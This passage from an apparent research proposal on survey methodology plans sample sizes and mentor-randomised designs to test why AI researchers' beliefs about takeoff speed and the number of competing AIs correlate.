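where 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 sets the power. Testing all three pairs of beliefs calls for a stricter threshold, which replaces 1.96 with 2.39.

| True correlation | People needed for one pair | People needed for all three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 47 | 62 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 113 |
| 0.2 | 194 | 258 |
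| 0.1 | 783 | 1,043 |

The 2021 survey had 75 respondents, which is nearly enough to detect a correlation of 0.3 but far too few to detect one of 0.2. Van Gunten's figures imply a correlation of about 0.3 for economists.

A survey needs a larger sample if colleagues tend to think alike. If each employer supplies ten people, and colleagues' answers to each question correlate at 0.3, the sample must be about 1.8 times as large (1 + 9 × 0.3 × 0.3), which raises it from 194 people to about 350. The organisers would have to invite more than 600 people at the 2021 survey's response rate of 56%, or about 1,500 at the 2020 philosophy survey's rate of 23%. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 might therefore require inviting most of the field, while detecting one of 0.3 is much more practical.

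### Following people from before they join

To separate the effects of hiring from those of later influence, the organisers would question applicants to jobs and training programmes before selection, then all of them again, including those turned down, after one and three years.

The best evidence would come from assigning mentors at random. Many applicants to a training programme could work equally well with either of two mentors, so a coin toss could decide which one they get. If trainees' views later moved towards those of their assigned mentor, hiring and earlier reading couldn't explain it. With a wide range of mentors, about 85 trainees would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.3 between a mentor's view and the change in the trainee's view.

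Mentors with unusual combinations of beliefs would be especially informative. For example, a mentor might expect a fast takeoff but many competing AIs. A trainee who simply absorbs her views will come to expect both, while one who adopts her view of takeoff but reasons about polarity for himself will probably move towards expecting a single winner. If he instead expects many AIs because she has convinced him that rivals will steal the leader's methods, he should give a lower probability than before to a single winner conditional on a fast takeoff.

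| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| People's conditional answers account for most of the correlation | Argument |
| People who revise their view of takeoff revise polarity by about as much as their earlier conditional answers imply | Argument |
| The correlation is just as strong among people with the same employer and mentor | Argument, or general worry |
| The correlation disappears among people with the same employer or mentor | Influence or hiring |
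| Applicants already hold the organisation's package before they join | Hiring or earlier reading |
| Trainees adopt a randomly assigned mentor's package, but their conditional answers don't support it | Influence |

Trainees can learn to recite conditional answers too. The organisers could therefore give everyone a new fact between two rounds of questions, such as a report that a leading company's model had been stolen, and tell only half of each mentor's trainees what the mentor thought of it. If only that half changed their answers, they would probably be following their mentor.
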